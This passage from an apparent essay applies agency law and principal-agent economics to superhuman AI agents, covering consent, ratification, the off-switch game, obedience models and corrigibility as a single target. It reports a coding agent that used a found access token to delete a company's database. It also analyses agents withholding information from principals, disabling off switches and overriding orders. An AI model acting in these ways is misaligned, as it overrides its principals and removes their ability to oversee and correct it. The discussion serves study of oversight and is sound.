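Now suppose she can keep up with only 2 per cent of the decisions. Her share of the choices falls to 2 per cent, the agent's rises to 88 per cent, and her expected value falls to 0.55. She has not delegated anything. She still signs about as many approvals as before and could legally refuse any of them, but the agent chose almost all of the projects she approves.

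How much the principal loses depends on how closely her interests match the agent's. Her expected value would fall only from 0.93 to 0.86 if *α* were 0.95, but from about 0.55 to 0.11 if it were 0.1. When a principal can seldom evaluate a proposal, her approval adds little protection, and she depends mostly on having an agent whose interests match hers.

In the model, a sensible principal might also stop checking. Each unit increase in *E* is worth *B*(1 − *αe*), which is smaller when the agent is better informed or more closely aligned with her. In the example, raising her chance of being informed by ten percentage points gains her 0.046. With an agent that is always informed and has an *α* of 0.95, the same increase gains her only 0.005. She could reasonably save the effort, provided that *α* really is 0.95. But if *α* fell, she would find out mainly by investigating, which she no longer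 does.

Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where investigating delays the project, the principal spends less time investigating when the decision is more urgent, and she approves without investigating if she trusts the agent enough. An AI agent that can finish a negotiation in seconds may make every decision look urgent.

Aghion and Tirole also find a reason for a capable agent to keep its principal ignorant. Suppose the agent has preliminary information that would make the principal's investigation easier. The agent gains from sharing it only if the principal's preferred project would give the agent, on average, more than a fraction *e* of its own best outcome, where *e* is the agent's chance of being informed. If *e* is 0.9, the project must give the agent more than 90 per cent of its best outcome. This applies to an AI only if its goals differ from the principal's,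 but if they do, greater skill would make it less forthcoming.

### What the model leaves out

Aghion and Tirole wrote about managers and staff, and some of their assumptions are too optimistic for superhuman agents. In the main model *α* is always positive, so an uninformed principal never expects to lose by approving, though they mention in a note that an agent might sometimes be able to impose very bad decisions. If *α* were −0.5 in the example with *E* at 0.02, approving everything would give the principal an expected value of −0.42. She would do better to refuse whatever she could not evaluate, but she would need to know that *α* was negative to see this. The model assumes that she knows *α*, which is one of the hardest things to find out about an AI agent.

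In another note, they describe how an uninformed principal can use her veto effectively. If one project would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that its proposal is not that one, even if she doesn't know which project is best. Such proof is close to what doctors and lawyers must provide, since it concerns the main danger rather than the method. But it requires what economists call hard information, which the principal can verify once she has it. A superhuman agent's assurance that a plan is safe may be soft information, which she can only believe or disbelieve.

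The principal in the model also knows whether she is informed. A real principal might read a persuasive report, mistakenly believe she understood the plan, and confidently approve it. She would consider the decision her own, although the agent had in effect made it.

### Is such consent valid?

On one view, consent without understanding is meaningless. Epstein (2006), in *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation*, calls legally effective consent a "legal fiction" and describes long-standing criticism that many consents institutions treated as valid did not reflect autonomous decisions. The consent of a principal who can evaluate only 2 per cent of what she approves seems a clear example.

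But if this were enough to make consent empty, much medical consent would be empty too. O'Neill can reply that a timid or conventional choice deserves the same protection as a reflective one, because consent exists to prevent deception and coercion. This is a good reply for patients, who benefit from other doctors' knowledge of the treatment. It is less satisfying for superhuman agents, since an agent might neither deceive nor coerce its principal and still make nearly all her decisions for her. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* also accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual view of consent but finds her proposal inadequate.

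A more moderate position is that the principal consents to a process or a level of risk, not to each act. Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* treats consent as a way of waiving obligations and rights in controlled and specific ways, but it need not be fully specific or explicit. The wholesaler's owner might consent to the agent negotiating any supply contract on standard terms, and accept a 1 per cent chance of a serious loss each year. She can understand that bargain without reading a contract, and section 8.06 allows consent to a specified type of act.

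It is hard to know whether the risk really is 1 per cent. The surgeon's figure came from a familiar operation, but a new agent may have no comparable record. A process that causes serious harm 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 independent trials without any. It would therefore take roughly 300 trials without serious harm to support a claim that the risk is below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 10,000. Software can run many trials more quickly than surgeons can, but the trials are informative only if they resemble the real work and any harm appears in time to be counted.

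Consent to a process can be a fair reason for the owner to bear a loss whose risk she accepted, but it does not show that she wanted the particular act that caused the loss, for the reason O'Neill gives about tissue and organs.

Another position limits such consent to acts that the principal can undo. This fits O'Neill's view that patients should be able to withdraw consent, although she concedes that a removed appendix cannot be put back. Aghion and Tirole describe a business version, which they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal may evaluate the project later and stop it at some cost. If stopping it costs 50, she will let a mistake that costs 40 stand but reverse one that costs 200. She can therefore still reverse large mistakes, as long as she discovers them.

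Suppose the owner could cancel any of the 3,000 contracts within 30 days. Reading 30 a day, she would get through 900 and could expect to find only 12 of the 40 pledges, even if she recognised every one she saw. She could cancel the 2,100 contracts she had not read, but she would lose the savings on all of them and might have no other supplies ready. A right to cancel is therefore valuable only if she can find the bad contracts in time or do without the good ones. She might also depend on the agent to tell her which acts are reversible, and many reversible acts could together have an irreversible effect.

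Requiring reversibility is sensible when the principal knows little about the risks, but as a general rule it would exclude too much. Patients validly consent to irreversible surgery without being able to judge the surgeon's technique, because people other than their own surgeon have studied the operation and know roughly how often it goes wrong. A principal could consent to a superhuman agent's irreversible acts on the same basis if she could learn the risks from a source independent of the agent.

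## Does approval after the fact mean anything without understanding?

The wholesaler's owner did not agree to the 40 pledges in advance, but she can approve them afterwards. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) quotes section 4.01 of the Restatement, which defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. If the agent pledged stock in March and the owner ratifies the pledge in June, the supplier's pledge is valid from March.

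US courts have not ruled definitively on whether a company can become responsible for an AI agent's out-of-bounds conduct by ratifying it, according to *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a guide from the law firm Venable. A court might hold the owner to the pledges without ratification if it regarded the AI as her tool or found apparent authority, which arises when the principal's words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If neither applies and the court follows the rules for human agents, the pledges bind the owner only if she ratifies them.

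### How a principal ratifies

A principal can ratify in words or by conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) repeats an example from the Restatement in which a used-car salesman, who has no authority to speak for the dealer in public, defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating him on the appearance.

Keeping the benefit of an act can also ratify it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a standard jury instruction, jurors may infer approval if a principal learns what the agent did and then voluntarily keeps the benefits. DeMott points out that silence alone does not show a principal's consent, even if she knows all the material facts, but past dealings may give the other party good reason to take her silence as consent. The UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019),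 an instruction for North Carolina juries, also treats silence as ratification when a principal is waiting to see whether a deal is profitable.

Section 4.07 bars partial ratification, so the owner cannot keep a supplier's lower price and reject the pledge the agent gave in exchange. By ratifying, she also takes on responsibility for how the agent got the contract, including any exaggeration to the supplier about the value of her stock. But the bar applies only within a single transaction, and the 40 contracts are with different suppliers, so she could presumably ratify 25 of them and reject the other 15.

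An owner who ratifies her agent's act may not be able to change her mind later. Under the Georgia Code's *Ratification Relates Back to Agent's Act; How Act Ratified* (2020), a principal cannot revoke a ratification. A Guam statute, *18 GCA § 20211*, allows revocation if the principal had "imperfect knowledge of the material facts". Neither statute would help an owner who knew the facts in June but understood their significance only in September.

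### Consent and fairness

DeMott describes ratification as a compromise between two aims that often conflict. The principal's approval has to be real consent, much like the consent that first gives an agent authority. The rules also have to be fair to the other party, who thought there was already a deal.

Her example of the consent requirement is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado appeal from 2008. A man injured in a car accident hired a lawyer, who sued the other driver. Without permission, the lawyer settled the claim with the driver's insurer for $25,000, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client then claimed and received $25,000 from a state bar fund that protects clients. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that his actions did not clearly amount to ratification, because nothing he had signed indicated that accepting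 the fund's money would approve the lawyer's deal. A principal has to approve something in particular, so an open-ended approval is ineffective.

Fairness matters because the right to ratify works like a free option. Suppose an agent makes 100 unauthorized contracts, and by the time the principal decides whether to ratify them, each is equally likely to be $1,000 better or $1,000 worse for her than the market. If she had to take them all, she could expect to break even, but if she can ratify only the good ones, she can expect to gain $50,000 at the other parties' expense. An AI agent that exceeds its authority thousands of times a night could make this option very valuable.

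The other party therefore has some protection. In the United States, it can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies. In Germany, it can demand an answer, and if the principal does not reply within two weeks, the law treats her as having refused. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, instead treated a failure to reply in time as ratification, but a later version treated it as refusal.

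When the principal is slow and the agent is fast, the default can determine the outcome for nearly every contract. If the purchasing agent had exceeded its authority in all 3,000 contracts and every supplier demanded an answer, the owner could read only 300 of them in two working weeks. Under the German rule she would lose the other 2,700, and under the early European rule she would be bound by them. Neither outcome would reflect her opinion of those contracts, because she would not have read them.

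### What the principal has to know

The consent requirement depends mainly on section 4.06, which protects a principal who didn't know she lacked material facts, but not one who "chose to ratify with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". If the owner signs believing she has seen everything important and later learns that she hasn't, she can disown the pledges, but if she suspected this when she signed, she may be bound by them.

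A principal who knows that something is missing can ask about it before she signs. If she chooses not to, it is fair that she bears the risk rather than the supplier, even though this seems to punish modesty. This reasoning is weaker if asking would not help her, as it might not with a superhuman agent whose answers she could not assess, but she could still refuse to sign.

Because courts cannot see what a principal suspected, they look at what she knew. Under a comment to section 4.06, she has assumed the risk if she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and ratified without investigating. The Ninth Circuit gives two of the Restatement's examples. In one, a principal knows his agent has bought a chandelier removed from an old building and approves the purchase without inspecting it, so he takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In the other, a principal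 receives a letter from a customer who is ordering more because of a new returns policy and better products. He knows there is no new policy and the products are no better, but ratifies the contract anyway, so he takes the risk that his agent lied to the customer.

In *Kristensen*, a man received an unwanted text message advertising loans. The sender, AC Referral, was one of thousands of firms that found customers for a marketing company called Click Media. Their contract allowed advertising by text and required AC Referral to obey the federal law on automated calls and texts, but AC Referral broke that law. The man argued that Click Media had ratified the illegal messages by taking the benefit and not investigating. The court disagreed because, although Click Media knew that its agent was sending texts, this was "commonplace" marketing and gave it no particular reason to suspect anything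 illegal.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Henderson*. United Student Aid Funds owned student loans and used a servicing company, which hired debt collectors. In its audits from 2000, 2009 and 2010, the fund found that collectors had called borrowers on numbers they had not agreed to be called on, and it recommended "corrective action". The servicing company kept using the collectors, and the fund did not object and kept receiving the loan payments. The court held that a jury could find that the fund had ratified the calls, because it either knew what the collectors were doing or knew enough to investigate. One of the three judges dissented. According to Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification*, he thought the decision came close to strict liability, or liability regardless of fault.

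The same court's model jury instruction is much more favorable to principals. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Taken literally, this would release anyone who signed knowing they lacked the facts, and hardly anyone could ratify a large batch of contracts. The instruction cites decisions from 1963 and 1974, while both newer opinions follow the Restatement's rule, which is stricter on principals. A published opinion carries more weight than a model instruction, so the owner would be unwise to rely on the instruction.

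### Knowing is less than understanding

All of these tests concern facts. Section 91 of the 1958 Restatement (Second) of Agency was the clearest about this. It defined material facts as those that substantially affect whether an obligation exists and how far it extends, as opposed to those that affect the value of the deal or the reasons for making it.

For a pledge, the facts about the obligation include which goods the supplier can take, for what debt and when. Whether another supplier would have given the same discount without a pledge is a fact about value. An owner who knew the facts about the obligation but not those about value had full knowledge under section 91. The present Restatement's rules on consent to disloyalty define material facts more broadly, as any that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. A court that used this definition for ratification might also require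 the owner to know some facts about value, but it still would not require her to be able to appraise them.

For most agents this makes little difference, because a shopkeeper who knows that her stock is security for a debt can work out what that means for her. But when an agent has combined thousands of terms in a way nobody else has noticed, the owner could read every word of the contracts and still miss their significance. She might not see, for example, that several suppliers could now cancel together. A court might count the combined effect as another fact she didn't know, in which case section 4.06 would release her, but somebody would first have to discover the effect and explain it to the court.

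### Four ways to approve the pledges

Suppose the owner runs a search, finds the 40 contracts and reads them, which takes her less than a day and a half. She decides the discounts are worth it and tells the suppliers so. She has ratified the pledges, and her approval is a real judgement. She may be wrong about whether the agent could have got better terms, but people who approve a human manager's contracts are often wrong about that too.

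But she might read a contract at the end of a long day and miss the pledge. A court can infer knowledge from circumstances, and might well infer that she knew what was in a contract she had read. She would then have ratified the pledge without forming any view of it.

More likely, she reads only the agent's report of lower costs and punctual deliveries, and replies "approved". If the report omits the pledges and nothing else about it is odd, she probably has not ratified them, because she has judged only the costs and deliveries. Knowing that a one-page summary of 3,000 contracts leaves things out is probably not enough, since Click Media knew in a general way that advertisers sometimes break the law, and the court wanted a more specific warning. The result might be different if the report described discounts so large that suppliers must have received something in return. If it said plainly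 that 40 suppliers could take her stock if she failed to pay, she would be committed, and she would have judged the main consequence even without seeing the contracts.

As agents become more capable, it becomes harder to compare their actions with what is commonplace. People know roughly what text advertising involves, so they can recognise a suspicious case, but nobody has a similar sense of what a superhuman purchasing agent normally does. If courts treated everything unfamiliar as a warning, the agent's principal would have assumed the risk nearly every time she approved anything, whereas she would almost never have assumed it if they treated nothing as a warning until it had gone wrong before. Either rule would determine who pays, but the result would depend little on how carefully she had looked.

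She might also sign with the contracts in front of her, knowing that she does not understand them. If she has all the facts but cannot follow them, she satisfies the knowledge rule. If she realises that she lacks some facts, she has assumed the risk. Either way, she has probably ratified the pledges. She is signing because she is willing to trust the agent, which can be a good judgement if it has a long record that she has checked. But she has not judged the pledges themselves, and she would have signed just as readily if the agent had also pledged her delivery vans.

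Finally, she might say nothing and keep the savings. If she knows about the pledges, a jury can treat this as approval, and in North Carolina she would have to reject each contract as a whole within a reasonable time to avoid ratifying it. If she never finds out, she has ratified nothing. If a bookkeeper mentions one strange clause and she does not look into it, she is in roughly the position of the student loan fund. Her silence might mean that she approves, is busy or cannot decide. According to DeMott, South African law is the most cautious about this because it recognizes ratification only if the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

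### Allocating loss without control

In several of these cases the owner's approval binds her even though it reflects little or no judgement about the pledges. This suggests that ratification could still allocate losses after it no longer helps principals control their agents.

*Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* (Harris, 2024) provides some support for separating approval from understanding. Harris examines the doctrine's history, particularly fifteen Supreme Court cases, and concludes that the question has always been whether to treat the agent's agreement as the principal's, not whether she personally agreed to the contract. Courts are justified in treating it as hers if she knew the material facts and then approved the deal, tried to benefit from it or waited too long to object. These are reasonable grounds for making her bear a loss that would otherwise fall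 on the supplier, even if she couldn't tell a good pledge from a bad one.

Suppose the owner reviews all 3,000 contracts, rejects every one in which she notices a pledge, and approves the rest. If she notices 90 per cent of the pledges, only 4 of the 2,964 contracts she approves contain one, or 0.13 per cent, compared with 1.33 per cent of the whole batch. If she notices 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, about 35 of the 2,995 she approves contain one, or 1.15 per cent. If a court infers that she knew what she had read, her approval has the same legal effect in both cases, even though her review caught most of the pledges in the first and few in the second.

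One objection is that allocating loss is a form of control, because a principal who may have to pay has a reason to supervise. Proskauer notes that every step the court thought the student loan fund could have taken would require much stronger oversight of outside firms. The objection is good when the principal knows how to supervise but has neglected to. The fund, for example, could have asked the servicing company to replace the collectors.

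The incentive is less helpful when the principal is unable to supervise her agent, and it may discourage her from looking. The fund's audits became evidence against it, whereas Click Media had made no comparable findings and won. An owner who samples her agent's contracts and finds something she cannot interpret now has a reason to investigate, and may be bound by the deal if she does not. She might be legally safer if she had never looked. She can still use the agent less, which would give her some crude control.

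Refusing to ratify also gives the suppliers a reason to be careful. A supplier who knows that the owner might disown a pledge can ask her about it before signing. She would then get 40 questions about pledges instead of 3,000 contracts, before the agent had committed her to anything. This seems to me the best argument for ratification as a means of oversight, because the suppliers are outsiders who may understand credit better than she does. But they have to recognise the term as unusual and be willing to wait for her reply. If AI agents negotiate for the suppliers too, and everybody signs within seconds, nobody will ask her.

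A human manager also learns from the owner's response. If she rejects the first pledge, he will probably not make a second. This was always the main way approval after the fact could guide future conduct, and it works only if her decisions depend at least partly on whether the acts were good or bad. An AI agent that learns from indiscriminate approval may learn only what she will approve.

### What approval cannot mend

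Ratification affects legal relations. A court can treat a contract as though the agent had never made it, but treating a file's deletion that way would not restore the file.

On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who said the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and assumed this would affect only the test environment. The deletion took about nine seconds, and Crane described about 30 hours of disruption.

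Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it power over the whole account, and had sent the delete command directly to Railway's servers. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent this way took effect immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and its chief executive said his staff restored the data within 30 minutes of his speaking to Crane.

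Crane's customers got their deleted data back because someone had stored a copy where the agent could not reach it. Ratification played no part in the recovery, since Crane disapproved of what the agent had done. His disapproval might have helped to decide who paid for the damage, but it did not restore any reservations.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions of this kind too. Such a delay makes approval after the fact more like approval in advance, because the owner of the data can object before the deletion becomes final. It works well for databases, since customers soon notice a missing one. It would help the wholesaler less, because a pledge has no visible effect until a supplier enforces it.

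Some acts can be reversed, but there are too many to approve one by one. If the owner approves "everything the agent did last night", that may be too open-ended to count as ratification. She could instead approve a specified type of contract, but she might then miss what the contracts do together. The same could happen even if she reviewed each one.

Suppose each of the 40 contracts saves her $2,000 a year and pledges a different $20,000 of stock, and she has a 2 per cent chance of being unable to pay in any year. Each contract looks sensible alone, because the expected annual loss is at most $400. But if she cannot pay one supplier, she probably cannot pay the others. By approving all 40, she gains $80,000 a year but takes on a 2 per cent annual chance of losing up to $800,000 of stock at once, which might close the business. She might accept that bargain if someone put it to her, but nobody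 does if she considers the contracts separately.

Repeated approval can also increase the agent's power. DeMott quotes a comment to section 2.02 of the Restatement, under which a principal's past acquiescence helps show what the agent could reasonably believe she wanted. If the owner knows about this year's 40 pledges and lets them stand, the agent has some reason to think she does not mind pledges. Later pledges may then be within its actual authority, and she would no longer be able to choose whether to ratify them. Suppliers who have seen her accept pledges may also be able to rely on apparent authority.

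With a human manager, this happens slowly enough for the owner to notice. If each quarter the manager went 10 per cent beyond the largest pledge she had let stand, the pledges would take two years to double. An AI agent that renegotiated every night could double them in eight days, while she was still reading the first night's contracts. Her acquiescence would widen the agent's authority only if she knew about the earlier pledges, so the owner most at risk is one who skims each morning's report, sees that it mentions pledges and moves on. She could prevent this by adding, when she approves the 40, that she will accept no more pledges.

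## What can an instruction mean when the principal cannot foresee the options?

If the owner tells the agent that she will accept no more pledges, she gives it an unusually clear instruction. Her original order, to cut supply costs by 10 per cent without endangering deliveries, did not mention pledges because she had not thought of them. Such gaps are unavoidable, and Sitkoff (2013) points out that a principal could rarely give instructions even for every situation she foresaw. The law therefore has rules for how agents should read orders that do not cover their situation.

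### How the law reads an instruction

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. The agent's authority depends on how it reasonably understands her words and objectives when it decides how to act. If the agent knows that she uses a word in a special sense, it must follow that sense. Otherwise it must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances and its fiduciary duty to her.

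An agent's fiduciary duty requires it to look for the principal's meaning when it interprets instructions, whereas strangers who sign a contract may each argue for the reading that suits them. *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014) links fiduciary duty to interpretation in this way.

In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. The manager understands that she may not bind the photographer in any other way. One cheque has a term printed on the back that releases the publisher from all claims by anyone who endorses it. The instruction to endorse cheques literally covers this one, but the manager has no authority to release the claims, because she does not believe the photographer wants that.

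The rule on incidental acts can also bind a principal to things she never considered. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about homeowners whose roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms on the packaging. The homeowners had probably never thought about the packaging, but the court held them to the terms because people who ask for a roof normally want their roofers to take the steps involved in providing it.

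An instruction can also lapse even if the principal says nothing. Under section 3.09, the agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If a supplier's factory burns down overnight, the agent should not renew the supplier's contract in the morning just because the owner is still asleep and has not cancelled the instruction.

When an order has two plausible meanings and there is time to ask, a reasonable agent will often ask. The assistant who paid $150 for a courier could not ask, because the employer was already on the phone. A purchasing agent that works at night could nearly always ask by waiting until morning.

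Once the meaning is clear, section 8.09 requires the agent to obey any lawful instruction, even an unwise one. An agent who thinks an order is foolish can argue against it, or resign under section 3.10, but may not carry out a better plan instead.

### An option nobody thought of

These rules depend on what the principal wants, but she may have no wishes yet about an option she has never imagined. The pledges are an easy case, since the owner would have an opinion as soon as someone described one. Suppose instead that the agent could save 14 per cent by linking all 3,000 contracts, so that each supplier's price depends on what the others deliver. Late deliveries would become rarer, but when one supplier failed, many others would fail with it. The owner's order does not settle whether this would endanger deliveries, because she did not distinguish between frequent small failures and rare large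 ones when she gave it.

The Restatement's reasonable person standard is not much help, because no person has been in the agent's position. The agent could try to work out what the owner would want if she understood the scheme as well as the agent does, but her answer might depend on how the scheme is explained. She might accept it after hearing about the average delay and refuse it after hearing about the worst week, though both accounts would be accurate. If so, the agent cannot find out what she wants by predicting her reaction, because its choice of explanation determines the reaction. Conitzer's human council faced a more extreme version of this problem with the ants.

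An agent could avoid the difficulty by using only options its principal had foreseen. Her instruction would then keep a fairly definite meaning, but she would lose most of the benefit of hiring an agent more skilled than she is.

### An agent that already knows the answer

An instruction can also fail for the opposite reason, when the agent knows the principal so well that she has nothing to add. Suppose that after several years the purchasing agent can predict with 99 per cent accuracy what the owner would decide about a contract after careful thought. It would be wrong on 30 contracts out of 3,000. If the owner read them all quickly, she might depart from her own careful judgement in 5 per cent, or 150. The agent would then follow her considered wishes more closely by acting on its predictions than by obeying her quick decisions.

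Section 2.01 requires an agent's belief about the principal's wishes to accord with something she has said or done, so the agent cannot rely on prediction alone. An agent that correctly guesses that the principal would love a new delivery van has no authority to buy one if nothing in her words or conduct gave it reason to think it could. But this requirement gives her little protection if her instructions are broad. Once she has told the agent to do whatever she would approve of, that instruction satisfies the requirement, and the agent may never need to consult her again.

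This treats an instruction only as information about what the principal wants. In agency law, the principal also uses instructions to control the agent, and she is entitled to want something her past behaviour would not have predicted. Whether an AI would respect that entitlement depends on its goals. Researchers have mostly studied AIs that care about the principal's instructions for the information they contain.

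### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for conditions under which an AI would want to leave its off switch working.

In the model, a robot is designed to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

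If the principal never makes mistakes, the robot does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by any alternative. She will let it proceed if the act is good for her and stop it if the act is bad, and both responses serve the robot's objective. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad for her.

The result changes when the human can err. In an example that is not from the original paper, an act is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it first asks a human who judges perfectly, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 7.

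Now suppose the judge is right with probability *q*, whether the act is good or bad. A good act goes ahead if she is right, and a bad one goes ahead if she is wrong, so asking is worth

0.7 × 10*q* − 0.3 × 20(1 − *q*) = 13*q* − 6.

Asking is worth 5.7 if the judge is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.5 if the judge tosses a coin. Asking is better than acting only if *q*, the probability that the judge is right, exceeds 7/13, or about 0.54.

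That threshold is low, but it rises with the agent's skill. If the robot's plans are good 95 per cent of the time, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 10.5*q* − 1, so asking is better only if the judge is right more than 90.5 per cent of the time. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time would be an excellent supervisor for the first robot, but this more skilled robot would do slightly better to act without asking her.

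The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. The robot has more reason to avoid a judge who often stops good acts than one who approves nearly everything, since the second does little good but also little harm. Suppose a judge never stops a good act and stops bad ones only as often as Anthropic's testers did, 13.6 per cent of the time. In the first example, asking her is worth about 1.8, which is still better than acting. The robot therefore has no strong reason to bypass her unless waiting loses too much value. If the delay reduced the value of asking by 1, the robot would do better not to ask.

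Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

*σ*² × (the human's sensitivity) − |*μ*| × (the chance that she overrules it).

Her sensitivity is how much more likely she is, on average, to allow an act as its value to her rises. The robot gains from waiting if it is uncertain and her decisions follow what is good for her, but it loses if she overrules its best guess for no good reason. As it learns more, *σ*² shrinks towards zero and only the loss remains. A robot that is certain what she wants will defer to her only if she never makes mistakes.

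People would sometimes want an agent that its user cannot switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a principal who cannot evaluate a superhuman agent's plans may be in roughly the toddler's position. Her position may even be worse than in their model, because the highest-stakes decisions could also be the hardest for her to judge.

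Designers could try to preserve deference by keeping the robot uncertain, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows when it has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too much certainty, which weakens the robot's reason to defer to an irrational human, and too much uncertainty, which makes it inefficient.

In the original model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. A purchasing agent could do the same if it had ten years of the owner's emails to learn from.

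Even a robot that knew exactly what a person valued might have reason to defer to her, because she may know a fact that it lacks. For example, the owner may have promised her stock to a customer. But an agent that defers because her judgement is valuable will stop deferring as her judgement approaches chance, which is when she most needs some other protection.

### When obedience costs value

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop what the robot proposes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives orders instead. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. One robot obeys every order, while another uses her orders as evidence of what she wants and does whatever seems best for her.

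With an accurate model of the human, the second robot can always do at least as well as the first, and it does better if she is not perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. In the long run it gains most with the people who make the most mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are poorer evidence.

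This seemingly strong argument against obedience depends on the robot's model being accurate. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that omitted things the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did well in the end.

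The purchasing agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it thinks the owner cares only about price and punctuality, and it has three offers. One is the cheapest and most punctual, one is the most expensive and slowest, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both measures. If the agent scores each offer by a weighted sum of the two measures, no combination of weights makes the middle offer the best. If the owner orders the agent to accept that offer, the agent will conclude that she has made a mistake, when in fact it is the only offer that does not require a pledge.

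Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model fits the human's orders. If following the model would too often have led the robot to disobey the first order, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

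They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now. That is sensible for a robot whose main weakness is a poor model of its owner. It is less helpful to the principal of a superhuman agent, because an agent with a very accurate model of its principal would be free to disobey.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that an intelligent machine that always does what people ask would be less useful and possibly unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong, so people should not accept every refusal. But then somebody has to know which refusals are mistaken, and a principal whose agent is better at the job may not know.

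### Making deference the goal

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that treats deference as an end in itself, and does not defer because the principal's judgement is valuable. Such an agent would keep deferring even if that judgement became poor. Harms calls the proposal Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). In his summary, he describes corrigibility as one fairly simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to accept shutdown.

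*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (CAST; Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding aim is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. The robot in the off-switch game disables the switch if it expects its principal to misuse it. A CAST agent should leave the switch alone however badly its principal might use it, because its purpose is to keep her able to use it.

CAST gives the agent a single target to avoid conflicts between goals. If low costs were also a goal in themselves, the agent would have a reason to resist any correction that raised them. Under CAST, it cuts costs because the owner told it to, and it should stop pursuing that aim as soon as she says so.

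Potham and Harms illustrate the idea with short cases for use in training. In one, a principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. They count this as a failure, because the agent pursued something other than the principal's control. In another, the agent finds the refrigerator door open and closes it, because food can be warmed later but spoiled food cannot be saved. It then tells the principal what it did.

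A third case shows a moral problem with making corrigibility an agent's only goal. If a principal demands a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, an agent that refuses has also failed as a corrigible agent. Potham and Harms would deal with bad principals by other means, including certification, audits and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Such limits seem necessary, but they have to come from outside the agent's single goal.

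A CAST agent would tell its principal more than section 8.11 of the Restatement requires. It would volunteer its reasoning, its uncertainties and possible flaws in its design, in terms she could understand. It would also check with her before taking irreversible steps or when an order was ambiguous. If she told it to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period, by what methods, and whether to report harm to others.

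This would have caught the pledges, provided the agent recognised them as a step the owner might not want. But it could also produce a lot of questions. If 2 per cent of 3,000 contracts raised a question, she would have 60 to answer each morning, which would take her two days at the rate she reads contracts.

Potham and Harms partly avoid the question of whether people must be able to understand an agent to correct it, because they make the agent responsible for being understood. They want its actions to be easy to reverse and "comprehensible to a human who takes time to think about them". Such an agent would reject the linked contracts unless it could explain them, and the owner would lose the savings from anything she could not follow.

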